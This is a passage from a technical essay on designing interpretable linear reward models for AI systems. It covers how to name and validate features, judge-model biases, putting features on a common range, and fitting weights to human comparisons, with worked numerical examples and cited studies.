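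It is easy to give a feature a name that reverses the meaning of its score, as an example from Bobu and colleagues shows. They describe the property their user teaches as horizontal distance from the laptop, but the learned score is largest when that distance is zero, because a trace starts where the feature is highest and theirs starts directly above the laptop. A correct reward would give this feature a negative weight, and an overseer who read "distance from laptop, negative" would think the robot was being rewarded for holding the cup over the keyboard. "Closeness to laptop" would be a better name.

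A feature scored in the wrong direction confuses the reader, and in Shi and Knox's process it can also keep the model from penalising bad outcomes. By default, their fitting method considers only weights of zero or more, which assumes that larger values are better. Longer trips, higher costs and sharper acceleration are all worse, so the model can penalise them only if the designer reverses these variables or allows negative weights. Scoring a few obviously good and obviously bad cases before fitting is enough to catch this error.

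A score should also keep rising as the property increases. One way to test an accuracy score, borrowing the idea of a feature trace, is to add factual errors to a correct answer one at a time and check that the score falls each time. A judge model's score might drop from 9 to 4 at the first error and stay there. The score would then show whether an answer has errors but not how many, and a weight "per point of accuracy" would mean little. Scores that hardly vary are also a problem. Bravansky and colleagues excluded features whose scores had a standard deviation below 1 on the ten-point scale, which is a sensible filter for vague features but could again remove rare, important ones.

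This test concerns the measurement and not people's tastes. A word count passes it even if readers stop wanting more after 300 words.

### Agreement with people and between judge models

An accuracy score has to be checked against people's ratings of accuracy. Existing preference data only tests whether the score predicts which answer won. A poor clarity score can pass that test because it follows general quality. If raters don't care about complexity, even a perfect measure of it won't predict their choices. Laguna and colleagues found that their methods of requesting labels led to different concept accuracy but about the same preference accuracy. The most informative test cases are pairs of answers that people rated far apart on one property and nearly equal on the others.

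If a judge model supplies the scores, they may also depend on which model it is. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, measured where six judge models differ from people. They assumed that

judge's score = β × human score + γ1 x1 + ... + γn xn

where each x is a property of the text, such as its length. A positive γ means that the judge favours the property more than people do, and a negative γ means that people favour it more. They fitted this to about 5,000 comparisons from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. Three properties had a statistically significant effect. The last column is the length figure divided by the creativity figure.

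| Judge model | Length | Creativity | Bold text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

All six judges reward length and creativity less than the site's visitors do, and bold text more. Earlier research warned that judge models favour long answers. These findings are compatible because a judge can reward length but reward it less than people do. A gap between the judges and the visitors shows only that they disagree, since either could be wrong.

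The coefficients for GPT-4.1-nano are three to four times those for GPT-4.1, but the ratio of the length coefficient to the creativity coefficient hardly varies between judges. Most of the spread probably comes from the scale of each judge's scores rather than from a stronger bias, because a judge whose scores vary more will have larger coefficients throughout. Replacing one of these judges with another probably wouldn't remove the shared bias, but it could change the size of the fitted weights even if the raters' preferences were the same.

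These judges gave overall verdicts, so their scores for a single named feature may behave differently. The three GPT models answered without reasoning while the other three reasoned first, so a difference between two judges may be due to the prompting. The data are also observational. When Maia Polo and colleagues looked only at technical questions, they found no significant differences, although that sample was smaller.

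A designer can run a simpler version of this check by scoring the same few hundred answers with two judge models and two wordings of the prompt. If the rankings agree and only the spread of scores differs, rescaling can correct the difference. If the rankings disagree, the feature's name doesn't identify a single property, and the feature's weight will depend on an arbitrary choice of judge or wording.

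### Changes that should not matter

The last check is to alter something irrelevant to the feature and see whether the score changes. Bolding key phrases or repeating the conclusion does not make an answer more accurate, so neither should raise its accuracy score. The designer makes such edits to a sample of answers, has the judge model score both versions, and looks at the average change.

Length often fails to be irrelevant in practice. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model with nineteen labelled outputs that a second network combines differently for each prompt. They found that most of the outputs were highly correlated with verbosity. To correct this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each output:

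corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity

They chose λ separately for each output, so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This takes little work and reduces an obvious bias, but it is a poor substitute for editing answers and rescoring them. Longer answers may be more helpful on average, in which case forcing the correlation to zero penalises helpful answers for being long. A zero correlation across different answers also doesn't prove that padding a particular answer doesn't change its score. And the correlation is zero only for answers like those in the reference dataset, which a policy in training will soon stop producing.

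The labels also need careful reading. Wang, Xiong and colleagues list all nineteen on the model's download page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, each with a prefix showing where its ratings came from. Helpfulness, complexity and instruction following each appear twice with different prefixes. The only readability output is for code, so anyone who drops the prefix would think the model measures the readability of prose. Several other labels, such as "prometheus-score" and "argilla-overall_quality", don't name a specific property.

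The same page works through an example in which a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest coefficient, 0.199, is for "code-complexity", although neither the question nor the answer contains any code. The second largest is −0.109, for verbosity. The combining network produces no negative numbers, so the minus sign must come from the length correction. The code-complexity output can't be measuring the complexity of code here, but it may still help predict which answer people prefer, and the combining network can give it a large weight for that reason alone.

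For this example, Wang and colleagues also compare five outputs with human ratings of the same properties. All five predictions are too low, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. An error that was the same for every answer would be harmless, but a single example can't show whether the error varies. Their main evidence for ArmoRM is its overall score of 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Laguna and colleagues criticise the lack of evaluation of the separate concepts. The criticism is fair, because a model can pick the better answer with mislabelled features as long as their scores help to predict the choice.

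## Putting features on a common range

A feature can pass all of these checks and still have a misleading weight. The accuracy score may rise with accuracy and ignore formatting, but the size of its weight also depends on whether the score is out of 10 or out of 100. Designers remove this dependence by putting all the features on a common range. They can do this in several ways, and each may rank the features' importance differently, so it helps to know what each ranking measures.

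### How the unit sets the size of a weight

Take a feature with score f and weight w. If a designer multiplies every score by a positive number c and divides the weight by c, the feature contributes exactly what it did before:

(w / c) × (c × f) = w × f

Multiplying a feature by a positive number c and dividing its weight by c leaves every reward and every predicted choice unchanged, so human feedback cannot show which version of the weight is right. Since c can be any positive number, the designer can make the weight as large or as small as they like. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives an example from ordinary regression, which also predicts an outcome with a weighted sum. In a national survey, the same relationship between men's height and the logarithm of their earnings has a weight of 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres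 and 1,549 in miles.

The designer can change a feature's unit before or after fitting with the same result, unless the fitting method penalises large weights. Subtracting a constant from a feature is also harmless, because it only shifts every reward by the same amount.

These two facts give the conversion formulas. Min-max scaling turns a chosen minimum a into 0 and a chosen maximum b into 1:

g = (f − a) / (b − a), so w × f = w(b − a) × g + a constant

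The rescaled weight is w(b − a). This is the feature's swing, the change in reward when the feature moves from the bottom of its range to the top. Standardisation subtracts the feature's average m in some dataset and divides by its standard deviation s, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average:

z = (f − m) / s, so w × f = w × s × z + a constant

The rescaled weight is w × s. Neither formula changes how the model ranks answers. They change only the size of the feature change that the weight describes, which is one original unit for a raw weight, the whole range after min-max scaling, and one standard deviation after standardisation.

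### One reward model, four orders

Suppose the designer of the invented assistant collects a dataset of answers. Accuracy runs from 6 to 9 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and length runs from 50 to 850 words with a standard deviation of 200. The assistant refuses in 2% of the answers. A yes-or-no feature that equals 1 in a share p of cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 for refusal. The raw weights for accuracy, length and refusal are still 0.30, 0.002 and −1.2, and the table uses their absolute values.

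| Scale | Accuracy | Words | Refusal | Largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 0.30 | 0.002 | 1.2 | refusal, accuracy, words |
| Accuracy from 0 to 10, words from 50 to 850 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | accuracy, words, refusal |
| Observed ranges | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | words, refusal, accuracy |
| One standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.17 | words, accuracy, refusal |

Someone editing an answer can use the raw weights to see how each change will affect the reward. Ranking the weights by size is much less useful, because it compares the effect of a single word with the effect of an entire refusal.

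The second row uses the full range that the judge model's instructions allow for accuracy. Length keeps its observed range because a word count has no natural maximum. This order shows how far each feature could move the reward, which is useful for predicting how the model would treat a wildly inaccurate answer. However, the raters never judged an answer with an accuracy score below 6, because the dataset had none. The 3.0 therefore relies on the assumption that a point lost between 0 and 6 counts as much as a point lost between 6 and 9.

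Observed ranges show the largest difference that each feature makes between any two answers in the dataset. The raters value accuracy as much as before, but it drops from first place to last because these answers are all fairly accurate.

The last row shows which feature accounts for most of the variation in reward across the dataset. If the features are uncorrelated, the variance of the reward is the sum of the squared standardised weights. Length then accounts for about 65% of the variance, accuracy for 23% and refusal for 11%. Refusal accounts for the least because only 2% of the answers contain one, but each refusal still lowers the reward by 1.2.

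People usually want to know whether raters care more about accuracy or about length. The answer depends on how much accuracy is compared with how many words, so none of the four orders settles it. The exchange rate between the two features is defined by specific amounts of both, so it doesn't depend on the choice of range. One accuracy point offsets 150 words in every row of the table.

### Outliers, skew and rare features

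Dividing a yes-or-no feature by its standard deviation makes its weight hard to interpret. If half of all answers were refusals, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and the standardised weight would describe the effect of half a refusal. Gelman leaves yes-or-no features at 0 and 1 and divides numeric features by two standard deviations. The weight of a numeric feature then describes a move from one standard deviation below the average to one above, or roughly from low to high. He tries this on a model that uses a 1992 election survey to predict which US party people identify with. Rescaling raises the weight on their parents' party from 0.49 to 1.66, which takes it from half the weight on being Black (0.98) to 1.7 times that weight.

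For the invented assistant, Gelman's rule gives refusal 1.2, words 0.80 and accuracy 0.48, which is a fifth order.

A designer can also define the range without looking at the data, by using an anchored scale, whose end points are described in words or examples. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, built four-level scales of this kind to help an expert choose how to remove an invasive crayfish from Swedish waters, and showed the expert short descriptions of the levels instead of the numbers. For an assistant's answers, the length scale might run from a paragraph of 100 words to a page of 600. With that scale and an accuracy scale from 0 (every claim wrong) to 10 (every claim right), the weights are accuracy 3.0, refusal 1.2 and words 1.0, the last of the features' six possible orders to appear.

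The methods also handle outliers and rare features differently. The table shows how the weight on length changes after adding one 4,050-word answer to a dataset of 1,000 answers that average 300 words. It also shows the weight on refusal when 2% of answers are refusals and when half are.

| Method | Words, before | Words, after | Refusal, 2% | Refusal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over the observed range | 1.6 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
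| Standardisation | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Gelman's rule | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Anchored scale | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Min-max scaling over the observed range is the most fragile method, since one very long answer in a thousand multiplies the weight on length by five. It also squeezes the other answers together, so that a 300-word answer falls from 0.31 on the common range to 0.06. Designers can avoid this by using percentiles, such as the 5th and the 95th, as the minimum and maximum. Gelman objects to hand-picked comparison points because someone has to supply them, so software can't rescale automatically. That is a drawback for a routine statistical procedure, but a small one for a designer with a dozen features.

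The standard deviation is less affected by an outlier but is hard to interpret for a skewed feature. Word counts are usually skewed, with many short answers and a few very long ones. If the average is 300 words and the standard deviation is 200, an answer two standard deviations below the average would have −100 words. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* (2023) mentions the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, as a more intuitive measure of spread for such data. A designer can also replace the word count with its logarithm. This changes the model as well as the scale, because the reward then rises by the same amount each time the length doubles, instead of with each added word.

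Standardisation is most likely to mislead an overseer when a yes-or-no feature is rare. If only one answer in a thousand were a refusal, the standardised weight would fall to 0.04. Many safety features are this rare, and a list sorted by standardised weight would put them at the bottom. Gelman argues, on the other side, that a full comparison of 0 with 1 could overstate the importance of a property that few cases have. He is right about what moves the reward across the dataset, but an overseer who asks how strongly the model discourages a refusal needs to see the unstandardised weight of 1.2.

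Replacing each score with its rank in the dataset removes the effect of outliers and skew. The longest answer gets the top rank whether it has 850 words or 4,050. But ranking isn't a linear change of scale, so the designer can't convert the old weight and has to fit the model again. In the new model, reward changes in proportion to rank instead of word count. If hundreds of answers have between 200 and 250 words and few have between 600 and 850, going from 200 to 250 words changes the reward more than going from 600 to 850. There is no obvious reason raters would respond that way. The gap between refusals and other answers also depends on how ties are ranked. If tied answers share their average rank, the gap is exactly half the range, however rare refusals are. If they all get the lowest rank of their group, the gap is 98% of the range for a 2% refusal rate. Ranks are therefore a poor choice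 for a reward model that people are supposed to read.

Anchored scales look best in the table, but that depends on well-chosen anchors. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models to choose between options such as two drugs, each described as low, medium or high on four attributes. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1 for every attribute and fitted weights by logistic regression on the differences between the options. This gave all four attributes the same range without rescaling, and the fitted weights predicted 80% of the models' choices on new problems. But "low" and "high" had no further description, so a large weight on safety may mean that the model values safety highly, or that it imagines a bigger gap between low and high safety than between low and high durability. Describing the end points in concrete terms would make it easier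 to tell these two explanations apart.

### Spread within a pair and across the dataset

Go and colleagues standardised each feature across their training answers before subtracting one answer's scores from the other's. Each weight is therefore the change in reward when its feature rises by one standard deviation, measured across the whole dataset. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so they never see that spread.

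Some users ask for a haiku and others for an essay, so length varies a lot across a dataset, but two answers to the haiku request are both short. Let r be the correlation between the scores of the two answers in a pair. If both have the standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

s × √(2(1 − r))

Suppose r is 0.8 for length, because the prompt largely determines length, and 0.2 for accuracy. The difference in length within a pair then has a standard deviation of 126 words, which corresponds to 0.25 in reward. For accuracy, the standard deviation is 1.01 points, which corresponds to 0.30. Accuracy therefore typically affects a comparison more than length does, even though length has the larger standardised weight (0.40 against 0.24).

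The spread within pairs is the right one for measuring what decided the raters' choices, since the rest of the variation never affected a choice. The same spread matters in best-of-n selection, where all the candidates answer one prompt. The weights that Go and colleagues fitted may therefore overstate the importance of features that vary mostly between prompts.

A designer who scales the differences directly should divide them by their standard deviation but not subtract their average. Preference datasets often list the preferred answer first, and in that case the average difference is evidence of what raters like. If the software subtracts it, a Bradley-Terry fit gives every feature a weight of zero.

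### Freezing and publishing the constants

The minimum and maximum, or the average and standard deviation, become part of the reward model once someone fits weights to the rescaled features. If software recalculates them on each new batch of answers, the reward changes without anyone deciding to change it.

Suppose the designer keeps the standardised weight on refusal at 0.17, and the share of refusals rises from 2% to 8%. The standard deviation then rises from 0.14 to 0.27. If it is recalculated, a single refusal lowers the reward by 0.62 instead of 1.2, so the penalty nearly halves when refusals become four times as common. Length has the same problem. If its standard deviation doubles to 400 words, each word adds half as much to the reward as before.

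The designer should calculate the scaling constants once, on a named dataset, and store them with the weights. Later answers can score below 0 or above 1. For example, on a scale from 50 to 850 words, an answer of 1,050 words scores 1.25. The formula still works for such answers, but training can push scores far outside the range of the answers the raters saw.

Readers also need the scaling constants. A published weight of 0.40 for length could mean 0.002 per word with a standard deviation of 200, or 0.0008 per word with a standard deviation of 500. A reader who knows the standard deviation can divide the published weight by it to recover the raw weight. If a judge model supplied the scores, the reader also needs to know the model and prompt, because some judges spread their scores more widely than others. Gelman recommends publishing his rescaled weights alongside the original ones, which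 is the simplest way to prevent confusion.

### Whether standardised weights measure importance

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to compare standardised weights at all. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a researcher who predicts how often people visit the doctor from the fruit they eat. Each apple per week lowers the number of visits by 1.5 and each orange by 0.25. Apples lower visits more per piece, but if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, oranges lower them more per dollar, by 5 visits rather than 3. Both comparisons make sense because each uses a common unit. The researcher then adds people's opinion of doctors, on a scale from 1 to 10, which has no unit in common with fruit. King argues that standardising can't supply one, because it adds no information.

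A more serious problem, in King's view, is that a standardised weight mixes the strength of a relationship with the spread of the data. In his example, three observations give a raw weight of 0.25 and a standardised weight of 0.50. Adding a fourth observation, exactly on the same line but far from the others, raises the feature's standard deviation from 1.16 to 8.39. This nearly doubles the standardised weight without changing the raw weight. King also divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, which limits the increase. Reward models usually omit that step, and without it the standardised weight would grow about sevenfold.

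The mixture can reverse a comparison, as the University of Virginia Library shows with simulated data. In one population, each unit of the feature adds 1 to the outcome, and the feature's standard deviation is 9. In the other, each unit adds 2 and the standard deviation is 4. The standardised weights are about 9 and 8, so the weaker relationship looks stronger. If these were two groups of raters, the group that cared half as much about the feature would appear to care more because the feature varied more in the answers it rated.

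This spread often depends on how researchers collected the data. The Library describes two studies of cholesterol and heart disease, one of people aged 40 to 59 and the other mostly of people aged 60 to 75. Cholesterol is related to age, so its spread probably differs between the two samples, and standardising would make the results harder to compare. The epidemiologists Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui had already called the use of standardised coefficients as measures of effect a "fallacy" in the title of a 1986 paper. When two datasets record the same feature in the same unit, comparing the raw weights is better, after allowing for any difference in rater consistency.

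Gelman accepts much of this. He agrees that standardising doesn't solve the problem of comparing different datasets, and he cites King on the point. But he argues that researchers run regressions routinely, and the usual alternative is to leave each variable in whatever unit the data file uses, which makes the results harder to read. He thinks a default that roughly compares low values with high ones gives the reader a reasonable starting point.

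The objection is decisive against treating a standardised weight as a measure of what raters value, but it is much weaker against claims about a particular dataset. If an overseer asks why rewards differ among these 1,000 answers, part of the explanation is how much their lengths varied. King allows that standard deviations may be the more natural unit for some psychological and attitude scales, if researchers justify the choice for each variable. Scores from a judge model resemble such scales, because a point of "clarity" has no meaning outside the judge's own scoring. Word counts already have a meaningful unit, so there is less reason to convert them to standard deviations.

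### Asking people for weights

Decision analysts help people choose between options with competing objectives. They often use the same weighted sum, and they usually get the weights by asking people. Ratings of how important each objective is are hard to use as weights. *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics* (Pape, 2020) explains why with the example of payroll. Paying staff correctly is essential to any company, but most companies already do it well, so better decisions about payroll would gain them little. Someone could sincerely rate payroll 10 out of 10 for importance, and that would be the wrong weight. Correct spelling is probably similar for chatbots, because readers care about it but it can't separate two answers that are both spelled correctly.

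A weight in a sum has to describe the value of a stated change in its feature. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. In a linear reward model, this is the exchange rate between two features. One can ask people for this rate directly ("How many extra words would make up for one lost point of accuracy?"), but many would find the question hard to answer.

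Swing weighting is a common alternative. The analyst sets a range for every feature and describes an imaginary option that is at the worst end of all of them. The person says which feature they would most like to move to its best end, and this swing gets 100 points. They then choose the next swing and rate it relative to the first, and do the same for the remaining features. The analyst divides each feature's points by the total to get weights that add up to 1.

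With the observed ranges, a rater whose preferences exactly match the invented reward model would give 100 points to length (from 50 to 850 words), 75 to not refusing and 56 to accuracy (from 6 to 9). If the analyst instead described accuracy as running from 0 to 10, the same rater, with the same preferences, would give 100 points to accuracy, 53 to length and 40 to not refusing. Swing weights are min-max weights obtained by asking the rater, so they depend on the range in the same way.

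Sahlin and colleagues point out that the method requires people to judge extreme combinations that may never occur, such as an answer that refuses the request but has 850 words. They instead had their expert pick a realistic reference outcome and compare it with outcomes that were worse on one attribute. Designers could do the same by starting from an ordinary answer and making one feature worse at a time.

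People also adjust their weights too little when a feature's range changes. If the range of accuracy shrinks from 0–10 to 6–9, its swing should fall to 30% of what it was. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights in the right direction but not by enough. The shortfall was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated them as ratios. This modestly supports fitting weights to choices instead of asking people for them.

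Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for attribute weights. Direct ratings of importance hardly changed with the attribute's range, while swing weights and trade-off judgements changed, but not enough. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the results on an index where 0 means no adjustment for range and 1 means the correct adjustment. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. The average in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments was 0.34. Trade-off judgements scored highest but aren't clearly the best method, because Fischer found that they gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

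Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested in 1978 that people have a plausible range in mind when they rate importance and see no reason to change their answer because the options on offer happen to be similar. If so, these results don't necessarily mean that people are careless. Monat describes six later experiments that fit this explanation. Participants ignored the range in five of them but responded strongly to it in the sixth, where the researchers had invented arbitrary scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. However, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better than the others.

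The same habit probably affects people who read fitted weights. Someone who sees "accuracy 0.9, length 1.6" without the ranges may think the weights apply to accuracy and length in general, and conclude that the raters were shallow. The ranges should therefore appear next to the weights, as in "accuracy from 6 to 9: 0.9".

Asking a language model which feature matters doesn't avoid the problem. When Freedman and Toni had their models name the most important attribute behind each choice, the answer matched the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time.

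Monat proposes keeping people's ordinary importance ratings, without asking them to adjust, and anchoring each scale at values they consider terrible and excellent. In his example, a buyer gives price 70% of the total weight and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Min-max scaling over these prices stretches the $200 difference across the full range from 0 to 10, so the cheapest car ranks first although it is no better than the others on anything else. If the scale instead runs from $20,000 as terrible to $12,000 as excellent, the three prices score between 4.9 and 5.1, and the most expensive car ranks first on its other merits.

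He tested this on 42 students and staff at his institute. With anchored scales and importance ratings, nobody preferred the cheapest car to the middle one, which cost $100 more, scored the same for performance and was slightly better on fuel economy and style. With observed ranges and swing weights, 14% preferred the cheapest car. The experiment shows that an observed range can be a bad choice when the options barely differ on a feature that people consider important. Monat chose cases where he expected observed ranges to fail, so the results don't show how often they fail in practice.

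Anchored scales and swing weights can be used together. Monat also doubts this, because the combination seems to correct for the range twice. But rescaling divides the difference between two scores by (b − a), and the swing weight multiplies it by the value of that same range, so the range cancels out. Importance ratings only give the right weights if the range the person has in mind matches the anchors. Swing weights make that range explicit, so they are the safer choice with anchored scales.

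All raters have to use the same anchors. When Monat asked participants to name a terrible price for a family car, their answers ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If raters each imagined their own worst and best answers, those would differ too, and a weight of 0.9 would mean something different for each rater.

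## Fitting the weights to human comparisons

Once a designer has fixed the features and their ranges, logistic regression can find the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. For a dozen features, the calculation takes seconds. But a default setting in the software, or a wrong assumption about how people choose, can change the weights without an error message.

### From choices to weights

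For each comparison, the designer subtracts one answer's feature scores from the other's and records which answer won. For the two answers about medicines, A minus B is −1 for accuracy, −300 for words and −1 for refusal. The weighted sum of these differences is the reward gap, and the Bradley-Terry model converts it into a probability. The regression then chooses the weights that minimise

loss = average of −ln P(the answer the rater chose)

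A prediction of 50% adds 0.69 to this average whichever answer wins. A prediction of 90% adds 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the average the most.

The designer should turn off the intercept, a constant that most regression software adds to every prediction. Here it would favor whichever answer is listed first. If the dataset always lists the preferred answer first, the intercept alone could predict every choice, and the weights would not show how much each feature matters to people.

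With a single feature, the fit needs only a calculator. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs in which one answer scores one unit higher on clarity and the two are equal on everything else. The clearer answer wins 73 times. The best-fitting weight is the one that predicts 73%:

0.73 = 1 / [1 + exp(−w)], so w = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

If the answers had differed by two units, the same win rate would give a weight of 0.5 per unit. No such formula exists for several features, but every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, so the software reaches the same lowest loss wherever it starts.

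The designer then checks the weights on comparisons that the regression did not use, perhaps a fifth of the total. Comparisons that share a prompt should all go on the same side of the split, or the test will be too easy. The loss is a better measure than the share of choices predicted correctly, because it also depends on how confident each prediction was. A held-out loss near 0.69 means the model does no better than predicting 50% for every comparison.

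### How a penalty makes the unit matter

If the clearer answer had won all 100 comparisons, the formula would give ln(1 / 0), which is infinite. This easily happens with rare features. If only twelve comparisons involve a refusal and the refusal loses every time, the loss keeps falling as the weight becomes more negative. Designers prevent this by adding a penalty on large weights, most often a squared one:

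loss + λ × (w1² + w2² + ... + wn²)

where λ sets how strong the penalty is. The widely used software library scikit-learn applies a squared penalty by default, so a designer may be using one without having chosen it.

Without a penalty, the choice of unit does not affect the fit, because the weight changes to compensate. A penalty on the squared weight makes the unit matter. A weight of 0.002 per word expresses the same preference for length as a weight of 2.0 per thousand words, but their squares are 0.000004 and 4, so the second penalty is a million times larger. The regression will therefore shrink the second weight much more than the first.

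Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out the size of this effect for ordinary linear regression. If the features are uncorrelated and the data contain no noise, a squared penalty multiplies each true weight by

n × variance / (n × variance + λ)

where n is the number of observations and the variance is in the unit used for fitting. The table applies this formula to the invented assistant, with the standard deviations from the previous section, 1,000 observations and a λ of 20. It shows all weights in their original units, whatever unit the fit used.

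| Scale used for fitting | Accuracy, per point | Length, per word | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.300 | 0.0020 | −1.20 |
| Points, words, 0 or 1 | 0.291 | 0.0020 | −0.59 |
| Points, thousands of words, 0 or 1 | 0.291 | 0.0013 | −0.59 |
| All three standardised | 0.294 | 0.0020 | −1.18 |

One point of accuracy should be worth 150 words of length. In the fitted model, it is worth about 145 words when length is measured in words and 218 when length is measured in thousands of words. The penalty on refusals falls by half in both cases because refusals are rare. A rare feature has a small variance, so the data only weakly constrain its weight.

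A squared penalty shrinks weights but doesn't set them exactly to zero. Designers who want a shorter list of features penalise the absolute values of the weights instead, a method called the lasso. In the same simplified setting, a feature stays in the model only if n × variance × |weight| is greater than λ. If λ is 100, the lasso keeps all three features when the designer standardises them. It drops refusal when length is measured in words, and both refusal and length when length is measured in thousands of words, leaving only accuracy.

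Similar reversals occur in real data. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four public datasets, once with standardised features and once with each feature divided by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under standardisation all had a weight of zero under the other method. They also simulated yes-or-no features that all had a true weight of 1. The fit without rescaling consistently gave a weight of zero to a feature present in 99% of cases.

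Standardising corrects this bias for the squared penalty. For the lasso, they recommend dividing yes-or-no features by their variance instead of their standard deviation. Both corrections make the estimated weights of rare features noisier, because the penalty shrinks them less. Their formulas don't apply exactly to logistic regression, but the bias has the same cause there, since the penalty is still the only part of the loss that depends on the features' units.

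Standardising the features is a good way to fit the weight on a rare refusal under a squared penalty. But standardised weights don't show an overseer clearly how much a rare refusal matters, so a designer can convert them back to the original units for the report. With fourteen features and 10,000 comparisons, it is simpler to leave out the penalty, unless some feature is so rare that its weight becomes infinite.

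### Choosing the next comparison

Many comparisons barely help fit the weights, because one answer is better on every feature and anyone would choose it. In active querying, an algorithm picks each comparison to narrow down the weights as much as possible. The third step of Shi and Knox's process does this geometrically.

Suppose a driving reward has two features, minutes saved and dollars saved. Someone who would rather save 10 minutes than $5 must value a minute at 50 cents or more. If they would rather save $10 than 10 minutes, they value a minute at $1 at most. On a graph with one weight on each axis, each answer corresponds to a straight line through the origin and rules out the weights on one side of it. The weights that agree with every answer so far form a wedge, which gets narrower with each question. With more features, the lines become flat surfaces and the wedge becomes a many-sided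 cone.

The algorithm calculates a central point of the remaining region and constructs two trips whose dividing surface passes through that point, so either answer removes a large part of the region. Because the trips need not come from recorded driving, the algorithm can always construct such a pair.

Shi and Knox take their limit on the number of questions from existing work on optimisation. It grows in proportion to

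n × log(nR / ε)

where n is the number of features, R is the radius of the box that contains all the weights considered at the start, and ε is the error that the designer will accept. For ten features, with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the expression is about 100 if the logarithm is to base 2. The formula omits a constant factor, so this is not a forecast of how many questions someone would have to answer. It does show that precision is cheap, since an error ten times smaller adds only about a third to the total.

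The tolerance ε is an error in a weight, so its meaning depends on the feature's unit. An error of 0.01 in the invented assistant's accuracy weight changes the reward by at most 0.1 over the full ten points. The same error in the weight per word changes the reward by 8 between an answer of 50 words and one of 850, which is five times the true effect of length. If the designer measures length in thousands of words, an error of 0.01 in the weight changes the reward by 0.008 between those two answers. If the designer puts every feature on a common range before the search, ε limits the error in each feature's swing. A designer who kept words as the unit would need an ε about a thousand times smaller to be safe, which adds roughly ten questions per feature before the constant factor.

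Shi and Knox present only the process and its theory, and have not tested it with people. Human error is likely to be the main difficulty, because one wrong answer permanently removes the true weights from the region. The algorithm never repeats a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means the algorithm has no way to detect a mistake.

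The most informative questions are also the ones people are most likely to get wrong. As the region of possible weights shrinks around the true weights, the person values the two trips in any comparison that cuts it in half almost equally, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a nearly random choice. Larger stakes would make errors less likely. Choosing between 100 minutes and $100 cuts the region in the same place as choosing between 10 minutes and $10, but the gap in reward is ten times as large. This works only if people value the hundredth minute as much as the first.

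The algorithm in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* gives every candidate set of weights a probability. Each answer lowers the probability of the weights that conflict with it but doesn't rule them out, so later answers can make up for a mistaken one.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

A choice between two drives shows which one the person prefers but not why. In that 2018 work, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues therefore asked after each comparison which feature was most responsible for the preference. They assumed that people usually name the feature with the largest product of weight and score difference. A rater who chose answer A about the medicines would most likely name refusal, which contributed most to the gap. The reply is therefore evidence of how much a feature contributed to one comparison, not of how much the rater cares about it in general.

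In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, asking the extra question produced more accurate weights from the same number of comparisons. Basu and colleagues then asked ten students to answer 20 comparisons with the extra question and 20 without it. Each student watched cars drive according to the two learned reward functions in ten new situations, and on average they chose the car trained with the extra question 74% of the time. This is a useful gain, but the sample is small. Both methods also used 20 comparisons, although answering two questions takes more effort than answering one.

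In an early trial with a few users, people unexpectedly made fewer errors in their comparisons when they also had to name a feature. Most of them thought the extra question had helped them compare. The algorithm also picked drives that differed on only a few features, which may have helped too.

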